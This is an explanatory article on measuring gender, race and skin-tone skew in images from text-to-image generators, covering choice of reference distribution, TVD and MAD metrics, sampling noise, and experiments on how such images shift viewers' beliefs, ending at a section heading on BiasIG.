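# Measuring demographic skew in AI-generated images of occupations and roles, and choosing a reference distribution

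## How skew is measured and why a reference distribution is needed

Text-to-image AI models, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Google's Imagen and OpenAI's DALL·E, turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. People use them for marketing, teaching materials and design. Many prompts describe a person only by occupation, as in "a photo of a nurse", but the resulting picture also shows an apparent gender, skin tone and age. Researchers generate many images from the same prompt, count how many show each demographic group, and compare the groups' shares with a second set of shares, called the reference distribution. Demographic skew is any difference between the two sets of shares.

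Skew is the distance between the generated images and a reference distribution, and it does not by itself imply unfairness. Suppose 90% of the nurses in a generator's images are women. The skew is 40 percentage points if the reference is half women and half men, but only about 3 points if the reference is the US workforce, where women made up 86.8% of registered nurses in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*.

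### From a prompt to a face

Most of these generators are diffusion models, which the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes as the dominant approach to realistic image generation. Developers train one on a very large collection of captioned images. They mix random noise into an image, and a neural network learns to predict how to remove the noise, given the noisy image, the noise level and the caption. In the Qwen version, the noisy image is x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε, where x₀ is the clean image, ε is the noise and t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise).

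Generation reverses this process. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into lists of numbers. The image network starts from pure random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps, guided at every step by the numbers from the prompt towards pictures that fit the words. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image to save computing power, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains, and a decoder then expands the result into pixels. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a different seed produces a different image. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as drawing a sample from p(x | c), the distribution of images x given the prompt c.

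A neutral prompt names an occupation or role but no gender, race, skin tone or age. A realistic portrait still has to show skin of some colour and a face that looks more or less old, so the missing details can only come from the random noise and the associations that the networks learned in training. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), traces some of these associations to the text encoder. If the encoder links "doctor" mainly with men, the range of likely pictures narrows before the image network starts work. The image network then adds associations from the pictures it trained on.

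When a prompt doesn't specify gender, different generators have different defaults. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports a test of four prompts that named no occupation, including "a person" and "someone", on Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Women appeared in 61.5% of the 3,200 pictures. That pooled figure describes neither product well, because GPT Image 1.5 showed men more than 60% of the time for three of the four prompts, while Gemini tended to show women.

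This is also why skew can only be measured over a set of images. A generator that showed men and women equally often would still produce a male programmer half the time. Auditors want to know how often the prompt leads to a picture that viewers read as a woman, which is a property of the whole distribution p(x | c). They can't read this frequency directly from the network, so they estimate it by generating many images and counting.

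Measured skew depends on which images are counted together. If a model drew every engineer as a man and every nurse as a woman, an equal mix of the two jobs would be exactly 50% women. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) generated 134 Midjourney images without specifying gender, one for each of 67 occupations in each of two prompt styles, and found a man in 73.9% of them. That figure is informative about Midjourney's general lean but almost useless for any one occupation, because each has only two images.

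### The audit, step by step

Each occupation in an audit needs a counterpart in the reference data, and the match can be poor. Gupta and Brown (2026) audited 20 occupations in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, including "cleaner", which has no entry of its own in US labour statistics. The statistics do cover janitors, about 29% of them women by Gupta and Brown's figures, and housekeeping cleaners, about 89%. Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46% women and advised caution with it.

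The next step is to choose a template, the sentence into which each occupation is inserted. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, tried several and kept the ones that gave the clearest faces, "a portrait of a" for DALL·E 2 and "a photo of a" for Stable Diffusion. Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, used "A person who works as a [occupation]" and added instructions for a plain ID-style photograph of one person facing the camera. Gupta and Brown pooled the results from five neutral templates, including "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a". A single controlled template makes faces easier to label, but the result strictly holds only for that wording. Using several templates averages over some of the variation in how people write prompts.

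The auditor now generates N images for each occupation. Naik and Nushi used 50 per prompt in their main audit; Gupta and Brown used 100 per occupation for each model, as did Mucher and colleagues. The auditor should also record whether the images come from a model, meaning the image generator alone, or from a system built around one. A commercial product may add words to the user's prompt before the model receives it, or filter the images afterwards, so an audit of the product measures the combined effect of the model and these steps.

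Some of the images will be unusable. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of hospital professions in six models, describes pictures with two people and pictures with nobody. Naik and Nushi had to drop whole occupations, which left them with 44. The prompts "a garbage collector" and "a truck driver" mostly produced containers and trucks, photographers held cameras in front of their faces, and tax collectors came out as caricatures.

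Discarding images changes the denominator. If 8 of 100 images show no face and 46 of the other 92 show women, the share of women is 50% rather than 46%. Discarding images can also bias the result. If a model tends to draw male firefighters in breathing masks and female firefighters without them, an auditor who discards images with covered faces will overstate the share of women. Readers won't be able to tell from the published percentage unless the auditor also reports the discards.

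Next, researchers label the person in each image. A generated face belongs to no real person, so it has no true gender or race to check the label against. The label records only how a viewer or program classifies the picture. Naik and Nushi paid three crowd workers to judge each image, took the majority answer, and excluded images on which all three disagreed. *Beyond the Prompt* also used hand labelling. Larger audits usually use an attribute classifier, which is software that assigns the labels. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, and Mucher and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, to place each person in one of five racial categories. Classifier errors can change the measured share of each group. Skin tone needs its own measure, such as the six-step Fitzpatrick scale or the ten-step Monk scale.

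Once the images are labeled, a group's share is its count divided by the number of usable images. The remaining step is to compare this share with a reference distribution.

### Two ways to state the distance

The simplest measure is the percentage-point gap:

gap = share in the images − share in the reference

The sign of the gap depends on the order of subtraction, which varies between papers. Gupta and Brown subtract the workforce share from the image share, so a negative gap for women means that the images show fewer women than the reference. Naik and Nushi subtract the image share from the workforce share, so in their charts a positive bar means the same thing. Gupta and Brown also call their measure an "amplification gap". The name is a little confusing, because many researchers use "amplification" to mean that the output is more skewed than the images the model trained on. "Workforce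 gap" is a plainer name for the difference from labour statistics.

A gap describes one group at a time. For race or skin tone, with four or six or ten categories, auditors often want one number for the whole distribution. Mucher and colleagues use total variation distance, or TVD. For image shares P and reference shares Q over a set of groups g,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(g) − Q(g)|

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no group in common. In an invented case with four groups, the images split 70, 5, 20 and 5 percent, and the reference splits 55, 15, 15 and 15 percent. The gaps are +15, −10, +5 and −10 points. Their absolute values add up to 40 points, and half of that gives a TVD of 0.20. The sum is halved because every surplus in one group is a shortfall in another, so the full sum counts each misplaced image twice. A TVD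 of 0.20 means that 20 of every 100 images would have to show someone from a different group for the two distributions to match.

With only two groups the measures coincide. Let p be the share of women in the images and q their share in the reference. The shares of men are 1 − p and 1 − q, and so

TVD = ½ · (|p − q| + |(1 − p) − (1 − q)|) = ½ · (|p − q| + |q − p|) = |p − q|

which is the gap without its sign. The loss of the sign matters in practice. A TVD of 0.20 on gender fits a set with 20 points too many women just as well as one with 20 points too few, and a reader who sees only the TVD can't tell which.

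### How much of a gap is noise

An audit sees only N draws from a distribution that could produce endlessly many. If an auditor ran the same prompt again with new seeds, the count would come out a little different. For a share p̂ from n independent images, the usual 95% confidence interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

Each image works like the toss of a possibly unfair coin. The number of heads follows a binomial distribution, which is approximately normal for large n, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. The 95% interval is widest when p̂ is 50%. At that value, 100 images give an interval of ±9.8 points, the figure Gupta and Brown report for their occupation-level results. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

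The formula fails near the extremes. If all 100 images show men, it returns an interval of zero width, which leaves no uncertainty that the model never draws women. But a model that draws women 3% of the time would still produce only men in about one of every twenty sets of 100 images.

TVD has a related problem. It can't go below zero, so sampling noise tends to push it upwards instead of cancelling out. Even a generator that produces women and men in equal shares would show an average distance from equality of about 4 percentage points in sets of 100 images, and much more in very small samples.

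The interval covers random sampling variation under one set-up. It doesn't include labelling errors or the effect of rewording the prompt, either of which can be larger than 9.8 points.

### The choice of reference

None of this arithmetic works without a Q to compare with, and there are several in use:

- An equal-shares reference gives every group the same share, so 50% women and 50% men for any job.
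- A workforce reference takes the shares among people who hold the job, usually from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.
- A training-data reference takes the shares in the training images whose captions mention the occupation.
- A census reference takes the shares in the population of a place, such as a country or a city.
- Image-search results, which Naik and Nushi set beside the labour statistics, give the shares that a search engine returns for the same occupation.
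- A declared target is a distribution that a user or developer states in advance, so that an auditor can check the images against it.

The images cannot show which of these is right. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), which works with declared targets, states that any target is normative, including a statistical one. Mucher and colleagues compare their images with census data but decline to say what an unbiased model would be. Naik and Nushi add that matching the labour statistics does not make a model fair, because bias also shaped who holds the jobs.

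Even with a reference distribution, an auditor still has to decide how large a gap counts as a failure. Smith and colleagues find that many audits name a target and measure the distance to it without setting a tolerance. Without a tolerance, these audits can't determine whether a gap is a failure.

The choice of reference distribution can greatly change the measured skew. Suppose an auditor generates 100 usable images of "computer programmer" and 30 of them show women. The confidence interval for the share of women is roughly 21% to 39%.

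| Reference | Women in the reference | Gap for women | Larger than the sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | −20 points | Yes |
| US workforce | 22% | +8 points | No |
| Training images (invented figure) | 25% | +5 points | No |

The same 30 pictures of women put their share 20 points below equality and 8 or 5 points above the other two standards. Both positive gaps are within the margin of error, so a careful auditor would say that the images are compatible with the workforce share and the training images but clearly short of equality. That conclusion depends on the sample size. With 400 images and again 30% women, the interval would shrink to ±4.5 points, and both positive gaps would fall outside it.

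The 22% workforce figure is real. Gupta and Brown use it for programmers, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics recorded women's share as 22.1% in 2022. That share had dropped to 17.8% by 2024 and was 18.5% in 2025. The share of women among the invented programmers is 11.5 percentage points above the 2025 figure, which is more than the sampling error. An auditor who updated the reference would now report a clear surplus of women in the same images, while one who used equal shares would report a clear shortage.

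Shares move even more in small occupations. Women made up 65.1% of technical writers in the 2022 table and 46.9% in the 2025 table. A good part of that 18-point drop is probably survey noise, because the figures come from a household survey and the country has only about 54,000 technical writers. The 2022 and 2024 tables show a dash instead of a share for surgeons.

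## Experiments on what skewed pictures do to viewers' beliefs

The right reference distribution depends partly on what harm skewed pictures do. If viewers form false beliefs about who does a job, that is a clear reason to match pictures to the workforce, but other harms may call for a different standard. Researchers have mostly tested the effect on beliefs, first with image search results and later with AI-generated pictures. The effects are generally small, and one large study found no increase in bias after people saw stereotypical AI pictures.

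### Estimates of who holds a job

*Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) begins with an audit of Google Images. In July 2013, the researchers downloaded the top 100 results for each of 96 occupations and paid three crowd workers to label the gender of the people in each picture. They kept the 45 occupations with usable labels and dropped "firefighter" because most of its pictures were dark silhouettes.

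Women's share of the search results was slightly lower than their share of the job in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. Kay and colleagues estimated that a job held equally by women and men would have about 45% women in its search results (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%). The search results also seemed to exaggerate existing imbalances, though this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Both tendencies reduced the number of women shown in male-dominated jobs, but they roughly cancelled out in female-dominated jobs.

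The researchers then tested whether such pictures change beliefs. They asked US participants what percentage of the people in various occupations are women. Two weeks later they showed the same participants a small set of search results for each occupation, with a mix of women and men that the researchers had chosen, and immediately asked for the percentage again. The answers fitted this equation:

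later estimate = 0.074 + 0.803 · earlier estimate + 0.070 · share of women shown

The paper's headline figure, a shift of about 7%, comes from the last coefficient (standard error 0.024). It means that if two people start with the same estimate, and one sees only men while the other sees only women, their later estimates will differ by 7 percentage points. Real search results were far less lopsided on average. By the same equation, a 5-point shortfall of women in the pictures would lower a viewer's estimate by about a third of a point.

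Most participants needed little correction because their first estimates tracked the labour statistics well. The real shares accounted for 72% of the variation in those estimates (R² = 0.72).

AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2025), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran a similar test with faces from Stable Diffusion XL. They recruited US residents through Prolific, an online survey platform, and showed each one six faces. In the gender experiment, the faces depicted accountants, mathematicians or tailors. Some participants saw six men, and others saw three men and three women. They then estimated what percentage of people in that job in the US are men. In the race experiment, the faces depicted chefs, dietitians or journalists. Participants saw either six White faces or one face from each of six racial groups, and estimated what percentage of people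 in that job are White. In two more experiments, participants estimated how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. For each question, a separate group of 135 people answered without seeing any pictures.

In all four experiments, people who saw the varied faces gave lower percentages than people who saw none. The uniform faces raised the percentages in three experiments, but in the experiment on race, six White faces made no significant difference. It didn't seem to matter whether participants believed an AI or an artist had made the pictures, although the researchers had planned their sample to detect medium-sized effects and could have missed a small one.

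The all-male sets were plausible. AlDahoul and colleagues generated 10,000 pictures of accountants with the same model, and only 9.3% showed women. Six pictures drawn at random from that collection would all show men about 56% of the time (0.907⁶).

AlDahoul and colleagues treat a higher estimate as more biased and a lower one as less biased, without comparing either with the true share. Suppose that 70% of the people in some job are men and a viewer guesses 65%. If a balanced set of pictures lowers the guess to 55%, this counts as a reduction in bias, even though the viewer is now further from the truth. The experiments are good evidence that six pictures can shift estimates towards the mix shown, but whether balanced pictures make those estimates more accurate depends on the job.

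### Associations and snap judgements

People can also associate a job with one gender without misjudging how many men and women do it. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested whether pictures strengthen such associations more than text does. They recruited a nationally representative US sample of 450 people, and 423 finished the task. Participants in one group searched Google Images for 22 occupations each and uploaded a picture for each occupation. Those in a second group did the same with Google News and written descriptions, while a control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (women) to 1 (men).

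The researchers measured how far these ratings were from zero in either direction. On average, the image group's ratings were 0.06 further from zero than those of the text group and the control group (p < 0.001 for both). The text and control groups hardly differed. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62.

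Pictures had a stronger effect than text partly because a written description can leave gender out. But their effect was also stronger when the text did mention gender. Participants who uploaded a gendered picture gave ratings that averaged 0.41 from zero, compared with 0.35 for those who uploaded a gendered description.

This experiment provides limited evidence about the effects of skew because Guilbeault and colleagues didn't vary the mix of women and men in the search results. They compared pictures with text, not skewed pictures with balanced ones. Pictures that matched the workforce exactly might have strengthened the associations too. Google's results were also fairly close to the workforce on average. Across 685 occupations, they averaged 0.15 on the same scale, against 0.08 for the labour statistics, or 57.5% men in the pictures and 54% in the jobs. The ratings also aren't estimates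 of the share of women or men in each occupation. Someone can associate nursing strongly with women and still know that about one US nurse in eight is a man.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for photos of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. In their experiment, 100 participants looked at six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They made this choice 100 times before and 100 times after viewing the generated pictures, which appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds.

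Participants picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the generated images and 38.2% after. In a control group that saw abstract fractals instead, the figure fell from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two changes is about 7 percentage points, or 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.02), and a follow-up experiment replicated the result. This is the clearest evidence that an image generator's real output can shift a social judgement, at least for one occupation and for a short time.

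Pictures might also affect associations that people don't report. Psychologists try to measure these with the implicit association test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. A positive score means that someone sorts faster when words for men and words for brilliance share a key. Sim, Brigham and colleagues used this test in three studies with 1,881 US participants in total (*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias*, 2025). Participants chose prompts from a menu, as if trying out a new image generator, and saw four Stable Diffusion XL pictures for each of 12 occupations. The researchers controlled how many of the four showed women.

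| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No pictures at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| All four pictures match the stereotype | 0.18 | – | – |
| At least three of four match it | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four go against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

*Average implicit bias scores in the three studies by Sim and colleagues. A higher score means a stronger association of men with brilliance.*

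Stereotypical pictures did not raise the scores, and balanced pictures did not lower them. Pictures that completely reversed the stereotype, such as four female physicists and four male nurses, produced the only promising result. In Study 1 they lowered the score by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects (p = 0.009). In Study 2 the score was lower than in the group that saw no pictures (p = 0.049), but not significantly lower than in the group that saw objects. In Study 3 the effect disappeared. Averaged over the three studies, the difference from the objects-only groups is about 0.04, small enough to be sampling noise.

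Sim and colleagues suggest that Study 3 may have failed because it ran in February 2025, just after the US presidential inauguration, when people were tired of news about diversity and AI. That is possible, but chance explains the pattern at least as well. The researchers think that brief exposure to stereotypical pictures adds little to an association that people already hold. They also asked participants directly whether men are more likely to be brilliant, and the pictures made no difference to the answers in Study 1.

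Guilbeault and colleagues did find higher implicit scores after image searches, using a version of the test that measures how strongly people link men with science and women with the arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group (p = 0.005) and 0.05 higher than the text group, but the second difference was not significant. They call these results "suggestive", partly because the implicit scores were less stable across their studies than the ratings were.

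### Duration, everyday viewing and behaviour

Most of these studies measured beliefs within minutes of showing the pictures. Kay and colleagues asked their question on the next page. Guilbeault and colleagues repeated the implicit test three days later and found that only the image group still scored above the control group. This suggests a lasting effect, but the implicit test was the less reliable of their measures. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

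The viewing conditions were also unusual. In the search experiment, participants looked up one occupation after another for about 45 minutes, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Outside an experiment, people see generated pictures alongside photographs, films and real colleagues, which could dilute the effect. Alternatively, small effects could add up over years, as cultivation theory proposes for television. Sim and colleagues found that more frequent users of image generators hold more sexist views, but this is a correlation, and the views may have come first.

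Some evidence concerns behaviour, mainly which pictures people choose. Kay and colleagues asked participants to select one search result for a business presentation, and they tended to choose a picture of someone of the gender that dominates the job. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* reports five experiments with 2,994 US adults, in which offering fewer stereotypical pictures reduced biased choices, while awareness of the problem was not enough to prevent them. On hiring, Sim and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vlasceanu and Amodio in which people who had seen stereotypical search results favoured men more strongly than did people who had seen less stereotypical ones. These tasks are very different from a real employer's decision or a student's choice of course.

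### Which reference each harm supports

Of the harms that skewed pictures might cause, these experiments best address false beliefs about who does a job. That harm is a reason to use the actual workforce as the reference distribution, because viewers who treat pictures as a sample of the people in a job will be least misled if the two match. Kay and colleagues call this the "reality model" of image search.

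Small sets of pictures are hard to make accurate, though. Even if 86.8% of a generator's nurses were women, matching the US workforce exactly, about 57% of its four-picture sets would show only women (0.868⁴), so most users who saw just one set would see no male nurses.

Accurate pictures also do little to correct a viewer who is already mistaken. For example, a viewer might think that hardly any programmers are women, when the US share is 18.5%. By Kay and colleagues' equation, replacing an all-male set with an accurate one would raise this viewer's estimate by 1.3 percentage points, and replacing it with a half-female set would raise it by 3.5. The half-female set would correct this viewer faster but push a well-informed viewer's estimate too high, so accurate proportions aren't always the best choice, even when the goal is accurate beliefs.

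Skewed pictures may also discourage people from entering an occupation. A girl who sees only male engineers may conclude that engineering isn't for people like her, and Kay and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's beliefs about their own abilities influenced their career choices. Accurate pictures would do little to prevent this, because an accurate set of pictures of programmers is still mostly male. Preventing discouragement is therefore a reason to choose equal shares, or a declared target above women's current share of the workforce. It isn't a reason to choose 50% in particular, since one or two women in a set might be enough. None of the experiments described here measured whether viewers' ambitions changed at any share.

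Counting women may also miss what discourages people, because a set of pictures could be exactly half women and still make them look unprofessional or inappropriate. In a study by Kay and colleagues, crowd workers tended to rate search results showing people in jobs dominated by the other gender as less professional and more inappropriate. The researchers named this the "sexy construction worker problem", after the sexualised women that a search for construction workers returned.

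The objection to unequal visibility concerns who appears in the pictures, whatever viewers conclude from them. It is a claim about fairness, so experiments on beliefs can't confirm or refute it. It clearly counts against a generator that almost never shows some group, but the reference it supports depends on whether groups or individual people should be equally visible. If groups should be, each of six racial groups should appear in a sixth of the pictures, as in AlDahoul and colleagues' varied sets. If individual people should be, larger groups should appear more often, and the reference is a census. The two standards give nearly the same reference for women and men but can give very different ones for race.

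Walsh, writing for UC Berkeley, describes a *Nature* study of 1.4 million online images and videos in which women consistently looked younger than men across 3,495 occupational and social categories. A collection with this age gap could contain equal numbers of women and men and still show few older women.

People disagree about which standard image generators should use. In Study 3, Sim and colleagues had participants choose a policy, and 44% wanted pictures to reflect the actual numbers of women and men in each job, while 32.4% wanted equal numbers. Another 18.3% said it doesn't matter, and only 4% wanted pictures that reverse the stereotype. Women's answers depended on what they had just seen. Those who had seen only objects mostly chose accuracy, while most of those who had seen balanced or reversed pictures chose equal numbers. Men mostly preferred accuracy whatever they had seen.

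## DALL-Eval: scoring against equal shares

Cho, Zala and Bansal (2022) built *DALL-EVAL*, one of the first benchmarks for social bias in image generators. They held that professions such as nurse, doctor and teacher "should not be related to a specific gender or skin tone", so they called a uniform distribution "unbiased" and measured how far each model's images were from it. Many researchers still use this standard, although few defend it at length.

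### The prompts and the score

Cho and colleagues combined 83 professions with three subjects ("a man", "a woman" and "a person") to write prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse". They added three prompts that named no profession, for a total of 252. They generated nine images per prompt from each of three openly available models: minDALL-E (a small imitation of the original DALL·E), Karlo and Stable Diffusion v1.4.

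Only the "a person" prompts are gender-neutral. The other two-thirds specify a gender, and Cho and colleagues used them to compare clothing. Stable Diffusion showed 35% of the men and 19% of the women in suits, and 20% of the men and none of the women in ties.

DALL-Eval labelled gender by asking BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, whether the person looked male or female. In the first version of the paper, the researchers measured skin tone by segmenting the skin by colour, which confuses a dark face with a badly lit one. In the final version, published in 2023, they used software that located the face, estimated the skin's colour without the effect of the lighting, and chose the nearest of the ten Monk tones.

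The score is the mean absolute deviation (MAD) from equal shares:

MAD = (1/N) · Σ |pᵢ − 1/N|

Here N is the number of groups and pᵢ is the share of images in group i. With two genders, MAD is the distance between women's share and 50%, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. With ten skin tones, its maximum is 0.18, reached when every image has the same tone. Multiplying MAD by N/2 gives total variation distance (TVD), which makes the gender and skin tone scores easier to compare. A skin tone MAD of 0.17 is a TVD of 0.85, so 85 of every 100 images would need a different tone to reach equal shares.

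| Model | Average share of women | Gender MAD (max. 0.5) | Skin tone MAD (max. 0.18) | Professions with only one gender in all nine images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| minDALL-E | 38% | 0.198 | 0.169 | 3 of 83 |
| Karlo | 39% | 0.355 | 0.171 | 33 of 83 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 29% | 0.362 | 0.170 | 41 of 83 |

*Results from Cho and colleagues for neutral prompts, except that the skin tone results also draw on prompts naming a man or a woman. The first and last columns follow from their published gender values.*

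All three models drew more men than women overall. minDALL-E and Karlo have almost the same average share of women, but Karlo's MAD is nearly twice as high. Karlo drew every nurse as a woman and every surgeon as a man, and such extremes cancel out in an average.

Averages hide the skew in skin tone too. The models mostly produced tones 5 and 6 whatever the profession, and the average tone of about 5.1 or 5.2 is close to the 5.5 that a perfectly equal spread over the ten tones would give. Unlike the average, the MAD reflects the near absence of very light and very dark skin.

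### What nine images can show

Nine images are too few to measure one profession well. Even a generator that draws women and men with equal probability can't produce exactly 50% women in a set of nine, and it will often miss by a lot. Its expected distance from 50% is

(1/9) · Σ |k − 4.5| · C(9, k) / 2⁹ ≈ 0.137

where k, the number of women, runs from 0 to 9 and C(9, k) counts the ways to get k women in nine images. So a perfectly balanced generator would appear to be 13.7 percentage points off. For larger samples the expected distance shrinks to about 0.4/√n.

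*Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL*, by Cho, Zala and Bansal, lists a gender value for every profession. Averaging the 83 professions' distances from 50% gives 0.196, 0.358 and 0.363 for the three models, very close to the published scores. Pooling all the professions before measuring the distance would have given about 0.13, 0.11 and 0.21. The published scores are therefore averages of distances that each come from nine images, and they keep the noise that pooling would have mostly removed. A perfectly balanced model would score about 0.137, not 0, however many professions the benchmark covered.

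It would be wrong to subtract 0.137 from every score, though, because the noise inflates small skews much more than large ones:

| True share of women | True distance from 50% | Average measured distance, 9 images | Average measured distance, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 points | 13.7 points | 4.0 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 15.8 points | 10.1 points |
| 90% | 40 points | 40.0 points | 40.0 points |

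If the true share is 90%, random error raises the measured share about as often as it lowers it, and almost never moves it across 50%, so the errors cancel. When the true share is near 50%, an error in either direction counts as skew.

The main finding holds despite this problem. A balanced generator would produce nine people of the same gender for about one profession in 250, but Stable Diffusion did so for almost half of the professions. minDALL-E's score is also clearly above 0.137, but a good part of it is probably noise, so minDALL-E likely differs from the other two models more than the table suggests.

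Results for single professions are much weaker. Cho and colleagues mention singers as a case where the models differ, because minDALL-E drew three women out of nine and the other two models drew six and seven. A balanced generator would produce a split at least as uneven as 6–3 about half the time.

### Why use equal shares?

Equal shares were the usual reference distribution by 2024. Wan, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation*, reviewed 36 papers and found that most measured how evenly groups appeared. Under one definition in *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024), a model is biased if a neutral prompt doesn't give women and men equal probabilities.

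One argument for equal shares is that no group should be the default. If "a person who works as a lawyer" nearly always produces a man, a user who wants a woman has to ask for one, while a user who wants a man doesn't. Equal shares put both users in the same position. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) finds this reasoning strongest for women and men, who each make up about half the population, and especially for well-paid jobs and leadership roles.

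Equal shares also avoid copying the past exclusion that labour statistics partly reflect. They are practical too, because they need no data. An auditor can apply them to a job missing from the labour statistics, or to a prompt such as "a person at a bus stop". The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* steers generators towards a chosen target, and it uses a uniform distribution when the user doesn't want it to rely on demographic statistics.

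One objection to equal shares is that they ignore facts about the job. Like TVD, MAD doesn't measure the direction of a skew, so a generator that matched the US workforce by drawing 87% of nurses as women would score no better than one that drew 87% of them as men. Whether that is a defect depends on what the pictures are for, and *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) leaves open whether 50–50 is the right ratio and who should decide. Smith and colleagues object more to treating the target as self-evidently fair than to the target itself. They also warn that a developer can reach 50–50 and still serve one group badly. Wan and colleagues worry about applying equal distributions everywhere, since in some settings the result is inaccurate or even offensive.

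### Equal shares of what?

A harder problem is that equal shares depend on how the auditor divides people into groups, so the target can change even when the images and the population stay the same. *EquiSteer* (2026), a method for steering generators towards equal shares, uses five racial categories, so its target for White people is 20%. With the six categories in AlDahoul and colleagues' experiments, the target would be 16.7%. If the categories are White, Black and Asian, Asian people should appear in a third of the images, but if the auditor separates East Asian from South Asian people, the two groups together should appear in half.

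Skin tone has the same problem, because auditors often merge the ten Monk tones into broader groups. The table gives the TVD from equal shares for two imaginary generators under four groupings. The first generator spreads its images equally over all ten tones. The second splits them equally between tones 5 and 6, which is roughly the pattern Cho and colleagues found.

| Grouping of the ten tones | Equal spread over all tones | Only tones 5 and 6 |
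|---|---|---|
| Ten separate tones | 0 | 0.80 |
| Light 1–5, dark 6–10 | 0 | 0 |
| Light 1–3, medium 4–6, dark 7–10 | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Light 1–2, medium 3–7, dark 8–10 | 0.17 | 0.67 |

The generator that never draws very light or very dark skin gets a perfect score with two groups. But with three groups of unequal width, the generator that draws every tone equally often is the one that appears skewed, because wider groups get more of its images. To reach equal thirds in the last row, it would have to draw each of tones 1 and 2 more than twice as often as each of tones 3 to 7.

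For gender, equal shares look natural with the usual two categories, but those categories leave out non-binary people. Adding a third category would raise their target from zero to a third of all images. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* discusses a similar case, transgender and cisgender people, and argues that equal rights don't require equal numbers in pictures when the groups differ so much in size. That seems right, but it also means that the argument for 50% women depends partly on population shares, so it doesn't justify giving every group the same share.

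### Activities and household roles

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison with an even split to much more than occupations. Their 3,217 prompts covered 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. A typical prompt might be "a person who is baking" or "a person and a pillow". They worded each prompt five ways, replacing "a person" with phrases such as "someone" or "a colleague", and generated 40 images per wording from each of five models, two from the Flux family and three versions of Stable Diffusion. With the resulting 200 images per prompt and model, a balanced generator would differ from an even split by less than 3 percentage points on average, through chance alone.

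The researchers discarded images that showed no recognisable man or woman, or showed both. They also dropped a prompt for any model that produced fewer than 100 usable images. This left 2,293,295 images out of about 3.2 million. They called a prompt "female-dominated" if at least 70% of its images showed women and "male-dominated" if at most 30% did. These cut-offs are symmetrical around 50%, so equal shares are the implicit reference, but small deviations from 50% don't count as dominance.

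The models drew women in about 88% of images of baby care and 83% of images of shopping, but only 8% of images of car maintenance. Among household chores, women appeared in 68% of laundry images and 66% of dishwashing images, but 15% of lawn-mowing images. Men outnumbered women in the images for most prompts about paid work. Women appeared in only 34% of images of general work activities and 24% of images about money, including those of people worrying about it.

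Some prompts were less neutral than they looked. One group of activities, with women in only about 2% of the images, included prompts that mentioned a son. But the overall pattern is too broad for a few such prompts to explain, and the five models largely agreed on which prompts produced images of women and which of men.

Occupations were an extreme case. For objects, the share of women was most often around 40%, while images for most occupations showed almost only men. Women appeared in 96% of images of nursing jobs and about 1% of images of construction jobs. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) also found that profession prompts were the most skewed category in all three models it tested. An audit limited to occupations will therefore tend to overstate how skewed a generator is overall.

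Girrbach and colleagues could compare the images with US labour statistics for 365 of the occupations. Depending on the model, the images showed an even larger majority of men than the workforce did in 79% to 88% of the male-majority jobs. They exaggerated women's majority in only 41% to 63% of the female-majority jobs. So the models leaned towards men as well as exaggerating existing imbalances. For activities, places and objects, the researchers had no such statistics and could only suspect that the same was true. Time-use surveys in some countries record who does the laundry, but no obvious source records who stands near a wind farm. For prompts without such data, equal shares may be the only reference available.

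### BiasIG: many roles, a different reference

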